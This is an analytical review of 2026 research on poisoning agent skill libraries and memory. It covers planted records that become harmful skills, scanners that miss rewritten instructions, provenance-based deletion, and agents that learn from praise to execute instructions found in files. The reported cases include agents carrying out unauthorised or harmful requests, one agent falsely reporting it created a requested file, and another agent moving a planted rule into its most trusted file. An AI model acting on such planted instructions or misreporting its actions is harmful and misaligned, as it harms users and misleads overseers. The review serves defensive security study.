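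In *EvoSkill Injection*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had the attacker talk to the agent as its user and ask it to keep openly harmful behaviour. They prepared 800 conversations in eight categories of harm and allowed up to four attempts with each. An attempt succeeded if the agent, in a fresh session, loaded the stored skill and gave a harmful answer that the skill had clearly shaped. The main tests used AutoSkill, which writes skills from conversations, running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The full attack created a harmful skill in 43.5% of cases, made one more harmful in 54.6%, and established one as standard behaviour in 49.9%. The second figure can exceed the first because the later steps could create a skill where the first step had failed.

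### What the three studies have in common

In all three studies, the attacker did not alter the skill library, and the system's own skill-learning process stored the harmful behaviour. The choice of model also mattered a great deal in all three, and the newer OpenAI models resisted more than many others but were not immune. GPT-5.4 had the lowest total in the SkillClaw trials. When Kim and colleagues used it as both attacker and target, the three success rates fell to between 19.9% and 25.6%.

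The attacker's model can affect how often an attack succeeds as much as the target's model does. Kim and colleagues' attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a harmful skill in 12.4% of cases when GPT-4o-mini ran them and in 79.4% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. A low rate may therefore be due more to a weak attacker than to a safe system.

More supporting records also helped the attacker in *SkillPoison*. When Trace2Skill wrote the skill, the share of induced errors on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing rose from 23.5% with 5 records to 73.5% with 10 and 95.7% with 15. On a programming test it rose much less, from 13.8% to 36.6%. The rates in *EvoSkill Injection* also rise with the number of attempts, but this is a different effect. Kim and colleagues count a case as a success if any attempt worked, so the increase partly reflects the attacker's extra chances.

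Zhang and colleagues also found that repeated success alone often does little harm. With AutoSkill, the full attack cut accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences from 94% to 24%. When the researchers kept the same records but removed the notes that credited the habit for the success, accuracy was 96%, and accuracy on the sentence-meaning test also recovered fully. On the programming test, however, removing the notes raised accuracy only from 44.05% to 45.24%, compared with 53.57% without an attack.

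This matters for the honest case, because a web page doesn't come with notes addressed to the system that writes skills. On two of the three tests, real successes alone weren't enough to turn a local habit into a harmful general rule. They may have been enough on the programming test, and writing code is closer to the work agents keep setup skills for.

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that planted skills affect later answers. They asked attacked and clean agents 800 follow-up questions that contained no openly harmful request. With AutoSkill, the share of harmful answers rose from 6.5% in clean agents to 19.2% in attacked ones. With Voyager, the Minecraft system, it rose from 5.5% to 32.5%. The researchers chose questions that resembled the stored skills, so ordinary users would trigger the skills less often. Telling the AutoSkill agent to distrust its skills reduced harmful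 answers to 8.4%, but the skills stayed in the library.

### Why their rates can't be compared

The rates of 91% for SkillClaw and 43.5% for AutoSkill don't show that SkillClaw is more vulnerable, because these studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues count skills that contain certain text. Zhang and colleagues count wrong answers to questions they selected because the planted habit might apply to them. Kim and colleagues count harmful answers in a new session. If an agent stored a harmful skill but then refused to use it, Kim and colleagues would count the attack as a failure, while Chen and colleagues would count it as a success.

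The attackers also have different amounts of control. In *PoisonedEvolution* they supply a tenth of the records. In *SkillPoison* they choose all 15 records from which the system writes its skill, so the results don't show what would happen if most of the records were clean. In *EvoSkill Injection* they are the agent's user, and an agent is supposed to give more weight to a user's requests than to a page it reads. *EvoSkill Injection* is therefore the least similar of the three to the setup example.

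The same attack on the same system has produced very different results. Chen and colleagues measured a 61.5% success rate for PoisonedEvolution on Trace2Skill. Zhang and colleagues tried it nine times before testing their own method. All nine attempts were rejected, and none produced the complete behaviour. If the true success rate were 61.5%, nine failures in a row would have a chance of about 1 in 5,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues required a complete behaviour, which may be a stricter standard, but that wouldn't explain why the system rejected the records outright.

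A later experiment in the same paper suggests an answer. Zhang and colleagues had every attack plant the same habit, one that is right for some tasks and wrong for others. Using an adapted version of PoisonedEvolution on Trace2Skill, they now caused errors on 93.55% of the eligible questions in the sentence-meaning test. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as the number of records, but the most likely reason for the change is that the planted behaviour no longer looked malicious. Chen and colleagues' inert test strings may have got through for the same reason. If so, a system's ability to reject suspicious records is a poor predictor of how it will treat a supplier's sensible advice. None of the three studies measured how often such advice gets into a skill when nobody is trying to put it there.

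## Can the result be recognised and removed once it has been rewritten?

A bad instruction in a skill does limited harm if someone spots it in the finished file, or learns that a source was bad and deletes whatever came from it. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues tested both safeguards at Tencent's Zhuque Lab in August 2026. Like Chen and colleagues, they planted records for a system to learn from and did not edit the skill library directly.

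### Fewer flags after rewriting

The data were 150 trajectories of an agent using simulated everyday apps, such as a music player and a payment service. In 65, the agent did something harmful, such as sending private data to an outsider, during what looked like an ordinary job. Another 65 had the same kinds of harm in openly malicious wording, and 20 were clean. Two systems turned the trajectories into skills. SkillX breaks each trajectory into several small skills, while Anything2Skill compiles documents and other records into fewer, longer ones. A single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the skills and also judged whether each trajectory or skill was malicious or benign.

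The judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised trajectories but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. With Anything2Skill's document mode, which reads a whole trajectory as one document, the judge flagged 100% of the trajectories and 44.4% of the skills. On both systems, rewriting seems to have made the planted material harder to detect.

For SkillX, however, one percentage is a share of trajectories and the other is a share of skills. SkillX turned 65 trajectories into 264 skills, about four each, and the judge flagged 64 of the trajectories and 30 of the skills. A trajectory is malicious if any part of it is, but most of the skills made from it may be harmless. In one of the paper's cases, a planted trajectory produced one skill that retrieves the songs in a user's library and another that emails song details to a backup address. The judge would be right to pass the first skill.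 If only one skill per trajectory kept the harmful action, a perfect detector would flag 65 of the 264 skills, or 24.6%, so splitting alone could account for most of the fall in the percentage flagged.

The paper's second detector, a list of fixed text patterns, supports the same conclusion. Its rate fell from 44.6% of trajectories to 11.0% of skills, but these percentages work out to 29 of 65 trajectories and 29 of 264 skills, so the number of hits did not change.

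Ying and colleagues don't rule out this explanation. They say their experiment cannot separate the possible causes, which they list as wording, generated descriptions, code structure and the detector's sensitivity. They don't list the loss of the harmful action. In their method section, they say they will measure whether each record yields a skill containing that action, but they report only whether it yields any skill at all. They also give no judge results for the clean trajectories, so the 98.5% may partly reflect a judge that flags trajectories too readily.

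Splitting can't be the whole explanation, though. The 30 flagged skills came from at most 30 trajectories, so at most 46% of the 65 disguised trajectories produced a flagged skill. The rest either lost their harmful action, in which case rewriting made them safer, or passed it on in skills that the judge missed. The judge flagged 65 of the 241 skills made from the openly malicious trajectories, an average of one per trajectory. If the disguised trajectories kept their harmful actions equally often, the judge missed a little over half of them. Nobody checked the skills, so this is only a guess.

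Anything2Skill gives a cleaner comparison, because it made only 30 skills from the 27 disguised trajectories it used. The judge flagged 12 of the 27 outputs (44.4%). None of the openly malicious trajectories produced a skill, and neither did the other 38 disguised ones, so the fall in the flagged share from 100% to 44.4% compares all 65 disguised trajectories with only the 27 that produced skills. Of the 65, 15 (23%) led to an output that the judge passed. In a second mode, which learns only from the user's messages, 7 of the 65 produced skills.

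The best evidence that rewriting hides harm comes from a smaller test. Ying and colleagues gave the judge samples of 30 skills with and without their names and documentation. It flagged 11 SkillX skills when given only the content and 3 when given the whole skill. For Anything2Skill, it flagged 14 and 8. Splitting can't explain these gaps because the skills were split in both conditions. The first gap is probably too large to be chance, though the second could be. A harmless-sounding description seems to make this judge less likely to flag the content beneath it. Without results for clean skills, it is unclear how many of the extra flags were correct.

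### What the 80% persistence figure means

Ying and colleagues tested deletion by running the same 25 tasks under three conditions. With the planted trajectory in the model's context, 17 tasks (68%) resulted in a violation by their measure. When the agent selected from the skill library instead, 10 did (40%). After the researchers deleted the source trajectories, 8 still did (32%). The headline figure of 80% persistence for skill-mediated attacks comes from dividing 8 by 10, and with so few tasks the true share could be from under half to nearly all.

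The drop from 10 to 8 is more likely due to variation between runs than to the deletion. The skills are in a separate library that the deletion didn't change, so the model had the same skills to choose from both times. If variation is the cause, the experiment confirms that deleting a record doesn't affect a skill made from it, as the system's design already implied. The raw trajectory was the more effective attack while it was stored, but deleting the records would have removed it.

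### Why 56.2% and 89.2% are not rates of compromise

Ying and colleagues also report that planted skills "triggered" on 56.2% of attack-oriented tasks with SkillX and 89.2% with Anything2Skill. A task counted as triggered if the judge and the text patterns flagged the selected skill as a violation, and no agent had to carry out the skill. The authors say these results are about selection, not live compromise.

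The libraries also made planted skills easy to select. In the SkillX test, 305 of the 356 skills came from planted trajectories, so a random pick would have been a planted skill 86% of the time. The 56.2% is 18 of 32 tasks, and 3 of 15 clean tasks also triggered. For Anything2Skill, the researchers built a library from the 30 planted skills and searched it with their own simple word-matching retriever. It returned a planted skill for 95% of clean tasks, but the library contained no other skills.

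Combining the stealth and trigger figures raises another problem, because the detectors that most planted skills passed in the first test also determine whether a skill has triggered. A skill that fools both detectors therefore can't count as triggered. The attacker wants a skill that escapes detection and does harm, and neither figure measures how often that happens.

A small extra test came closer to real behaviour. The researchers put planted skills directly into the model's prompt for four tasks, and the model wrote code containing a dangerous call in three of them. It wrote no such code in two clean tasks. The researchers did not run the code against a live service.

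The attack also transfers unevenly to other systems. When Zhang and colleagues tried SkillJack, the complete planted behaviour got into the skill in 3 of 9 attempts on Trace2Skill and none of 9 on AutoSkill. They later used the attack to plant a habit that was right for some tasks. On the sentence-meaning test, this habit caused errors on 84.41% of eligible questions with Trace2Skill and 12.37% with AutoSkill.

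### Reviewing skills and watching actions

Ying and colleagues tried two defences. In one, a model reviewed each new skill and blocked any it flagged. The other monitored the agent's actions and blocked those that matched any text pattern on a fixed list of 16.

The SkillX test used 15 attack-oriented tasks. The review blocked only 9.2% of the planted skills, yet just 1 of the 15 tasks triggered afterwards. The result is close to circular because the same model reviewed the skills and helped to score the outcome. Removing the skills a model flags will lower a score based on that model's flags, whatever happens to the harmful skills it misses.

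The action monitor did better, with no triggers in 15 tasks, but a true rate of up to about 20% could also produce that result. The researchers didn't measure how often the monitor blocks legitimate work. With both defences on, there were triggers in 2 of the 15 tasks. Ying and colleagues suggest that once the review had removed some skills, the agent selected others whose actions weren't on the monitor's list. This is plausible, but the differences between 0, 1 and 2 out of 15 are too small to show it.

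The researchers ran 20 clean tasks on Anything2Skill against the 30 planted skills. The review blocked 8 of them. The monitor's original list left the trigger rate at 17 of 20, because this system described the same actions in different words. After seeing the failures, the researchers extended the list to 54 patterns, and the rate fell to 4 of 20, or 1 of 20 with the review as well. They acknowledge that they tuned the list after the fact, so it would probably do worse on skills it wasn't fitted to.

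### What a scanner or a person can see in the finished file

Several companies now sell or give away scanners that check skills before installation. The security firm Trail of Bits tested such scanners and described the results in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026). The firm wrote four malicious skills, three of them in under an hour altogether. Between them, the four got past the scanners on two marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh, and a scanner made by Cisco.

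One of these skills, which closely resembles the setup example, pointed a project's package managers at a server that an attacker could control. Cisco's scanner, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed the server as a low-severity finding and declared the skill safe. Trail of Bits had contributed stricter format checks to the scanner, but they don't catch this skill because it follows the format. Whether the server is legitimate depends on who runs it, and no one can tell that from the file.

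Legitimate skills can look malicious for the same reason. Anthropic's own skills for Office files include a helper script that loads code into another program, which Trail of Bits considers about as suspicious as a skill can get. The script probably exists to work around a restriction in Anthropic's sandbox. Cisco's scanner gave it one low and one medium warning. The scanner has to rely on a skill's own unverified explanation to tell whether it is legitimate or malicious.

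A scanner can be made stricter, but it will then raise more false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested Cisco's scanner, at its default settings, on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. It caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones. If 10 skills in a library of 1,000 were malicious, a scanner with those rates would flag about 9 of them along with about 545 harmless skills, and a person would have to read about 60 flagged files to find each malicious one.

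Truong-Le and colleagues got better results by running each skill in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and giving a model a record of the run. The F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.70 when the model read only the skill. It rose to 0.85 with the sandbox record and to 0.89 when results from pattern-matching rules were added. The full system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the 60 benign ones. Sandboxing helps catch skills that do something visibly wrong, but the setup skill would probably pass because its installations succeed.

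Running several scanners doesn't give a clear answer either. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 public skills. Only one scanner flagged 81.9% of the skills that received any flag, and all three agreed on just 0.69% of the full collection. They differ partly because they inspect different things. One looks mainly for known malware in the bundled files, while another assesses the risk in a skill's instructions and permissions. *Context Matters* (2026) also found low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills. Koc and colleagues compared only automated verdicts, so their figures measure disagreement, not accuracy.

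None of these studies measured how well people recognise rewritten instructions. A person reviewing the setup skill could find out who runs the server, but would need the supplier's page to see that the advice was only for version 3. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a format that lets software hold back a new memory until a person has compared it with what is already stored. The comparison shows what would change, and an optional source field could lead the reviewer back to the original page.

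Trail of Bits recommends that organisations rely on curated collections, fix the versions they use and control who can update them. These measures protect against malicious strangers, but they do less against a bad instruction in a machine-written file, because the trusted party that wrote the file may have taken the instruction from somewhere else.

### Finding everything that came from a bad source

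If the supplier's server turns out to be compromised, the developer can search the skill library for its address and delete every line that mentions it, because the address survived the rewriting. A general habit, such as skipping a slow test, has no fixed text to search for, and two skills may express it in entirely different words. The developer can find those skills only if the software recorded which sources each skill drew on.

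Deleting only one copy doesn't help much. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes deletion as a cascade, since the same information may be in logs, summaries, cached prompts, shared memories and skills. *OBLIVION* (2026) points out that after a skill disappears from the list of installed skills, memory or old transcripts may still hold enough for an agent to rebuild it. In the setup example, if the developer deletes the skill but keeps the old sessions, the next round of skill writing could produce the same line again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a repair has to target the relation between a source and what came from it, rather than a single storage location.

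In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a system on this principle. It treats stored items as points in a graph, with a link from each item to everything made from it. When a source turns out to be bad, the system follows the links and withdraws every item it can reach. It then tries to rebuild the useful ones from the valid material that remains, and restores those that pass its checks. Six existing memory systems without this feature left 69.8–94.3% of affected items available. The new system left none when its links were complete, which its design guarantees because it withdraws everything the links lead to.

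The more informative result is what happens when links are missing. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available. With 5% missing, 61.8% did. These figures are about what one would expect if each item depended on a chain of 19 links, any one of which could break the trace:

1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%.

Real graphs are surely less regular than that, but the arithmetic shows why nearly complete records aren't enough. If one summary drops its sources, nothing that agents later make from it can be traced back to them. *Always-On Agents* makes the same point about systems that summarise without keeping links, which have already destroyed the path a deletion would follow.

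Even with links, removal can lose useful material. Zhao and colleagues could rebuild and approve only 5.1–45.1% of the items they considered repairable, depending on the test and the kind of change, and the rest stayed withdrawn. This matters for skills because one file may combine lessons from dozens of sessions, most of them sound. In Munirathinam's benchmark for cleaning up poisoned memory, deleting entries by their recorded source worked better than six other procedures, and detectors that judged the text itself scored far lower. But every automatic method failed on entries that mixed good and bad text.

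One compromise is to delete an item only when all its sources have been deleted. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that does this by counting each item's remaining sources. With the setup skill, however, the system might count the sessions of the 20 agents that merely followed the line as 20 more sources. The line would then survive the deletion of the supplier's page and the first session, unless the system could tell which sessions had only repeated the skill's advice.

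## Why do later agents obey a skill, and can ordinary learning make them more obedient?

A bad line that survives review and deletion does harm only if an agent acts on it. Much of the research on how often agents do this builds on Skill-Inject, a benchmark that Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published in February 2026. They put an unwanted instruction into an otherwise useful skill, gave an agent an ordinary task that called for the skill, and checked whether the agent carried out the instruction.

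### A file made entirely of instructions

Many defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data. The software marks a web page or an email as data, and the model learns not to obey anything inside the marks. A command in an email is suspicious because emails don't normally give the agent instructions. But a skill consists of instructions, and the agent loads it to follow them. The line about the supplier's server in the setup skill looks just like the lines around it, so a defence that searches for instructions among data can't single it out.

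A skill also starts with high authority. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an activated skill as an extension of the system prompt, though models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and the user. Ranking instructions by source therefore gives a bad line in a skill the same priority as the good ones. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern that task. Installing a skill does delegate some authority to it, but the file doesn't show the limits of that authority.

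The same model can resist commands in web pages and obey them in skills. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), models that had resisted all 140 hand-written browser injections followed harmful instructions in skill files during coding tasks. The most effective of 54 attack methods got GPT-5.4 to take the harmful action in 79 of 100 trials. Picking the best of 54 inflates that figure, and the browser attacks weren't matched to the skill attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how large the difference is.

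### What Skill-Inject measured

Skill-Inject has about 200 pairings of a task with a planted instruction. Some instructions are openly harmful, such as deleting every file on the machine. Others depend on context, since copying a document to an outside server may be a leak in one company and a routine backup in another. For these, the researchers tested each agent with no policy on the matter, with a policy that warned against the action, and with one that authorised it. A judge model then read the agent's command history and output. Unlike SkillJack's trigger rates, which count selections, these percentages count planted instructions that agents carried out:

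| Model | No policy | Policy warns against it | Policy authorises it | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6 | 45.3 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 18.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.9 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
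| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 41.0 | 58.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7 | 33.1 | 57.6 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6 | 56.8 | 85.6 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 42.4 | 68.3 | 42.7 |

The paper's text gives rates of 41% to 79% for the no-policy condition, which are higher than those in its full table. The table is probably right, because when Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) reran the context-dependent cases in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, they got 36.0% for Sonnet 4.5, close to the table's 32.4% and well below the text's 52%.

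Warnings lowered the average across the eleven models from 42.5% to 30.3%. They helped GPT-5.2 a great deal but didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each warning addressed the specific action that the researchers had planted, which a real developer couldn't do. When Fujinuma and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a general security policy instead, the rate fell from 36.0% to 26.6%. A warning that named the exact attack lowered it only to 23.0%.

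Having a second model clean the skills worked better. The rate fell to 12.9% when that model filtered files as the agent requested them, and to 7.2% when it rewrote them before the session. But little in the supplier's advice would prompt such a cleaner to remove it.

Under the authorising policy, by contrast, the agent should carry out the instruction. An agent that followed its organisation's policy perfectly would do so every time under the authorisation and never under the warning, a gap of 100 percentage points. The widest gap in the table is 29.5 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Opus 4.5 obeyed the instruction more often when warned than when authorised, and in one example it called the authorisation an attack. The researchers suspect that the policy text they added, which they hadn't tried hard to make look innocent, made the model suspicious. Some of this may therefore be due to wording,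 but the result agrees with what Zhan and colleagues found for memory notes, where models acted about equally often with and without the user's authorisation.

### Newer models

The companies have since replaced the models in the table, and evidence on later ones is patchy. *One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks modelled on Skill-Inject took effect within two attempts in 44.7% of cases on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rate for a single attempt must be between about 22% and 45%, so it may be no lower than Sonnet 4.5's, though the two studies used different cases.

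*Trojan's Whisper* (2026) tested misleading guidance in skills for OpenClaw, a personal agent that reads files, sends messages and takes other actions for its user. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted everything except bad advice about software packages. GPT-5.3 Codex was also vulnerable to attacks that leaked data or gave the attacker a lasting foothold. Bad package advice had the highest success rate overall, although the study used only two prompts per skill and model. In Chen and colleagues' SkillClaw trials, advice about package servers was the hardest of the four behaviours to get into a skill, but it may be among the easiest to get an agent to follow once it is there.

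Newer models aren't reliably safer against prompt injection in general, either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the model resisted. *SkillHarm*, another benchmark of attacks through skills, found that many apparent failures occurred because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file. This may partly explain Haiku 4.5's good result in Skill-Inject, since it also completed the fewest user tasks (64.8%) when given no policy.

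A refusal can also leave the planted instruction in place for the next session. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule in its memory and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it, so the rule persisted. GPT-5.2 never carried out one of the planted instructions, so the attack success rate was 0%. But it didn't recognise the instruction as malicious, and moved it into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

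### Learning to do what files say

All these tests start with a bad command in storage, but an agent can also become easier to attack without storing one. Suppose the developer in the setup example asks the agent to read the supplier's page and do what it says. The agent does, and the developer thanks it. The skill written from that session might advise later agents to carry out the steps they find in setup pages, without copying any line from the supplier's page. Next month another user asks only for a summary of a different page, and the agent runs the commands it finds there.

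*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn this habit from ordinary praise. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), whether a message is an instruction or data depends on the user's request, so an email is data when the user has asked for a summary of it. An agent that learns from a session therefore has to remember what the user asked for.

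The experiment ran on OpenClaw and had two phases. In the learning phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a file or message and complete the task described in it. If the agent did everything, the user thanked it. Otherwise the user pointed out what was missing and asked it to try again. No attacker took part, and the user had authorised every task, so the agent never received feedback that it should have left a task alone.

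A system called MetaClaw turned these conversations into skills. After each of 12 conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote up to three skills, and MetaClaw later put between 6 and 20 of these skills into the agent's system prompt. A second system, OpenClaw-RL, learned from the same kind of feedback by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model and stores no text.

In the test phase, the agent read new material that ended with a similar request from a third party. This time the user asked only for a report or a summary. There were five tasks with 40 test items each, and a program checked whether the agent had actually created the file, sent the message or added the person to a channel. Wang and colleagues ran the whole experiment with the learning material in three different orders. Averaged over the five tasks, the agents carried out this percentage of unauthorised requests:

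| Learning method and model | Before learning | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills, Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3 | 19.2 | 39.0 | 68.0 |
| Skills, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7 | 53.5 | 9.0 | 25.8 |
| Skills, GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0 | 38.5 | 34.0 | 50.5 |
| Skills, Inkling-Small | 2.2 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 39.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2 | 46.5 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
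| Reinforcement learning, Inkling-Small | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

The average rose in all 21 comparisons, so the direction of the effect is well supported for these models, but its size is much less certain. The paper's headline increases, 14.0–48.8 percentage points for skills and 3.0–39.3 for reinforcement learning, come from the first order alone. Across all three orders, the increase for skills ranges from 4.3 to 66.7 points. The increase for reinforcement learning never exceeds 10.8 points in the second and third orders.

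The agents usually still did what their users asked, which makes the change hard to notice. In one task, the agent had to send a colleague a summary of an email. Learned skills raised GPT-OSS-20B's success at this from 44.2% to 97.5%, but the same agent also added an unauthorised person to a channel in 62.5% of conversations. A publishing check like SkillClaw's would presumably have approved the change.

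To measure what the agents had lost, Wang and colleagues gave them the same files under both kinds of request and calculated an authorisation gap:

gap = share of tasks carried out when the user asked − share carried out when the user did not.

A careful and capable agent has a gap near 100 points. In the first order, unauthorised execution on these files rose in 25 of the 35 combinations of model, task and learning method. In those 25, the median gap fell from 93 to 39 points. The agents had mostly kept the ability to do the tasks but were much less likely to wait for the user to ask.

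### Three skill libraries

The skills themselves show how this happens. GPT-5.2 wrote each of the following three libraries from 12 authorised conversations.

In one task, an agent running GPT-OSS-120B reads a file in the user's online drive. The agent carried out 10.0% of the unauthorised requests to create another drive file before learning and 87.5% afterwards. Seven of the 17 skills in its prompt told it to execute instructions found in files, and eight more showed this in their examples. One skill told it to turn a file's instructions into a checklist and treat any undone item as an error. None of the 17 mentioned the user's permission.

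In a similar task using a text file in the agent's local workspace, the figure for Qwen3.8-27B was 0%, and the agent asked first or declined on all 40 test documents. Two of the 11 skills in the prompt separated the user's request from the file's instructions. One included an instruction to identify where an action had come from, and the other included an instruction to check whether the user wanted the file created.

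On the online drive task, Qwen3.8-27B carried out 45.0% of the unauthorised requests, up from 0% before learning. All six skills in its prompt were about the format or tone of replies, and none contained an instruction to execute anything. But their examples showed replies in which the agent had created a file that a document asked for, and the agent copied the pattern. This skill library is the hardest of the three to review, because someone checking each skill's stated purpose would find only advice about writing clear replies.

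The three cases differ in model or task as well as in their skills, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the wording. The order of the learning material also had a large effect. GPT-OSS-120B's result on the drive task was 87.5% in one order, but 17.5% and 0% in the other two.

### How well the experiment identifies the cause

Wang and colleagues call the failure authorisation conflation. They think the agent learns to execute tasks in files when it should learn to execute them only if the user asks. They tested this by varying the feedback for Qwen3.8-27B on the workspace task. After praise for carrying out the files' tasks, the agent carried out 35.8% of unauthorised requests. After criticism for doing so, or after practice on files that contained no task, it carried out none.

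They then mixed 12 plain reading requests into the original 12 conversations. When the extra files contained no task, the rate hardly changed, at 35.0%. When the extra files contained a task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone, the rate fell to 5.8%. This suggests that adding harmless reading isn't enough to stop the habit, and that the agent has to see cases where the right response is to leave a task alone.

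But each of these figures comes from a single skill library, so the drop from 35.0% to 5.8% could be partly luck. Across the paper's experiments, five libraries written for this same model and task, all with praise for carrying out the files' tasks, produced rates from 0% to 97.5%. The consistent direction of the results across 21 comparisons and the skills that explicitly state the over-general rule are better evidence for the explanation.

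*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar effect for harmful tasks. Agents that accumulated only records of carrying out such tasks became more compliant. Records of refusals limited compliance but made the agents worse at harmless tasks. Mixing the two kinds of records was a compromise between limiting compliance with harmful tasks and performing well on harmless ones.

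Wang and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their study. Each library came from a dozen conversations rather than months of use, and most of the services were simulated. The agents ran on fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

### A stored command and a learned habit

A habit of obeying files makes later agents follow whatever instructions the next file contains, whereas a stored command such as the supplier's line makes them do only one thing. An attacker can supply that next file long after the learning has finished. In a further test, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B seven skills containing instructions to execute requests in messages. It then carried out harmful requests in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without the skills. Most of the requests were for kinds of action absent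 from its training, such as deleting files. The researchers had screened the requests, so the rate for harmful requests in general is probably lower.

The habit is also not laundering as defined earlier, because no untrusted text gains authority when the system writes the skill. The user did authorise the tasks, and the skill omits only that condition. Searching each skill for outside commands would therefore find nothing, and there is no bad source to trace or delete.

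Marking file contents as data helped only partly. With one skill library, the markers and a rule requiring the user's permission cut the rate of unauthorised execution from 97.5% to 47.5%, but the rate had been zero for the agent without learned skills. When the defence failed, the agent reported that it had created a file as requested, although the user had only asked what an existing file said.

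A behavioural test would be more likely to catch the problem. Before and after each update to the skills, a developer could ask the agent once to follow the instructions in a file and once to summarise the same file, then compare the results.

Skills can also contain a safeguard. Of the 60 libraries in the main experiment, four had a rule to ask the user before carrying out an instruction found in the material, such as "ask for confirmation unless the user already explicitly authorized it". All four scored 0%, meaning that agents using them carried out none of the unauthorised requests, and these agents still completed at least 94.4% of authorised tasks. Two of the four libraries belonged to GPT-OSS-120B, which had carried out 10.0% and 13.3% of the unauthorised requests on the same tasks before learning, so these agents became safer. Eight libraries without such a rule also scored 0%. Four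 libraries picked at random from the 60 would all score 0% only about once in 1,000 tries, but that comparison ignores differences between models and tasks, and nobody has yet tested whether adding the rule to an unsafe library helps.

Where a rule appears in a skill seems to matter. Three of the skills in the harmful-request test said in their descriptions that they applied when the user had asked the agent to handle requests in a post. Their step-by-step procedures never checked whether the user had asked, and the agent followed the procedures anyway. Other parts of a skill can also weaken a good rule. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of public skills, notes that one step may loosen the requirement to ask while another tightens it, so a reviewer has to read the whole file. MetaClaw puts up to 20 skills into one prompt, so a reviewer would have to read them together.

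## Has this been shown in products people use?

This has been shown only in part. Researchers have demonstrated the problem, mostly in test systems, and Anthropic changed a widely used product after Cisco disclosed an attack on it. Businesses have also tried to plant text in the memories of AI assistants, though Microsoft, which found these attempts, saw no criminals behind them. As of December 2026, none of these cases shows the whole path in the setup example, where an agent reads a supplier's page and writes the advice into a skill, and a later agent obeys it.

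### A simulated travel assistant

In 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a demonstration by Faizan, *Beyond Prompt Injection*, in which a company's assistant reads a web page about flight disruption. Some of the page's text is hidden from human readers, but the program that extracts text for the model includes it. From this hidden text, the assistant stores the claim that a firm called ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that firm.

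None of this happened in a real assistant. The demonstration is a short Python program with no language model. It picks out "memories" by matching fixed phrases, saves them to a file, and prints them back when the user's question contains a word such as "travel". The program makes the idea easy to follow, but it can't show whether a real assistant would save the text or trust it a month later.

Faizan calls the program "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". But Forcepoint, which sells security products, markets the same work as "Working Exploits, Not Theory". TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported that the attack had already worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. That may refer to other people's research, since Faizan's post describes no test on any of the four.

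The hidden text contained both a false claim, that this firm is the official provider, and an instruction to always recommend it when travel changes are urgent. The claim could do harm without the instruction, because an assistant that believes it will probably recommend the firm. A filter that removes commands from memory would therefore leave a harmful claim in place. A reviewer can check the claim against the company's travel policy, but an instruction isn't true or false, so the reviewer has to find out who gave it and whether they had the right to.

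### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

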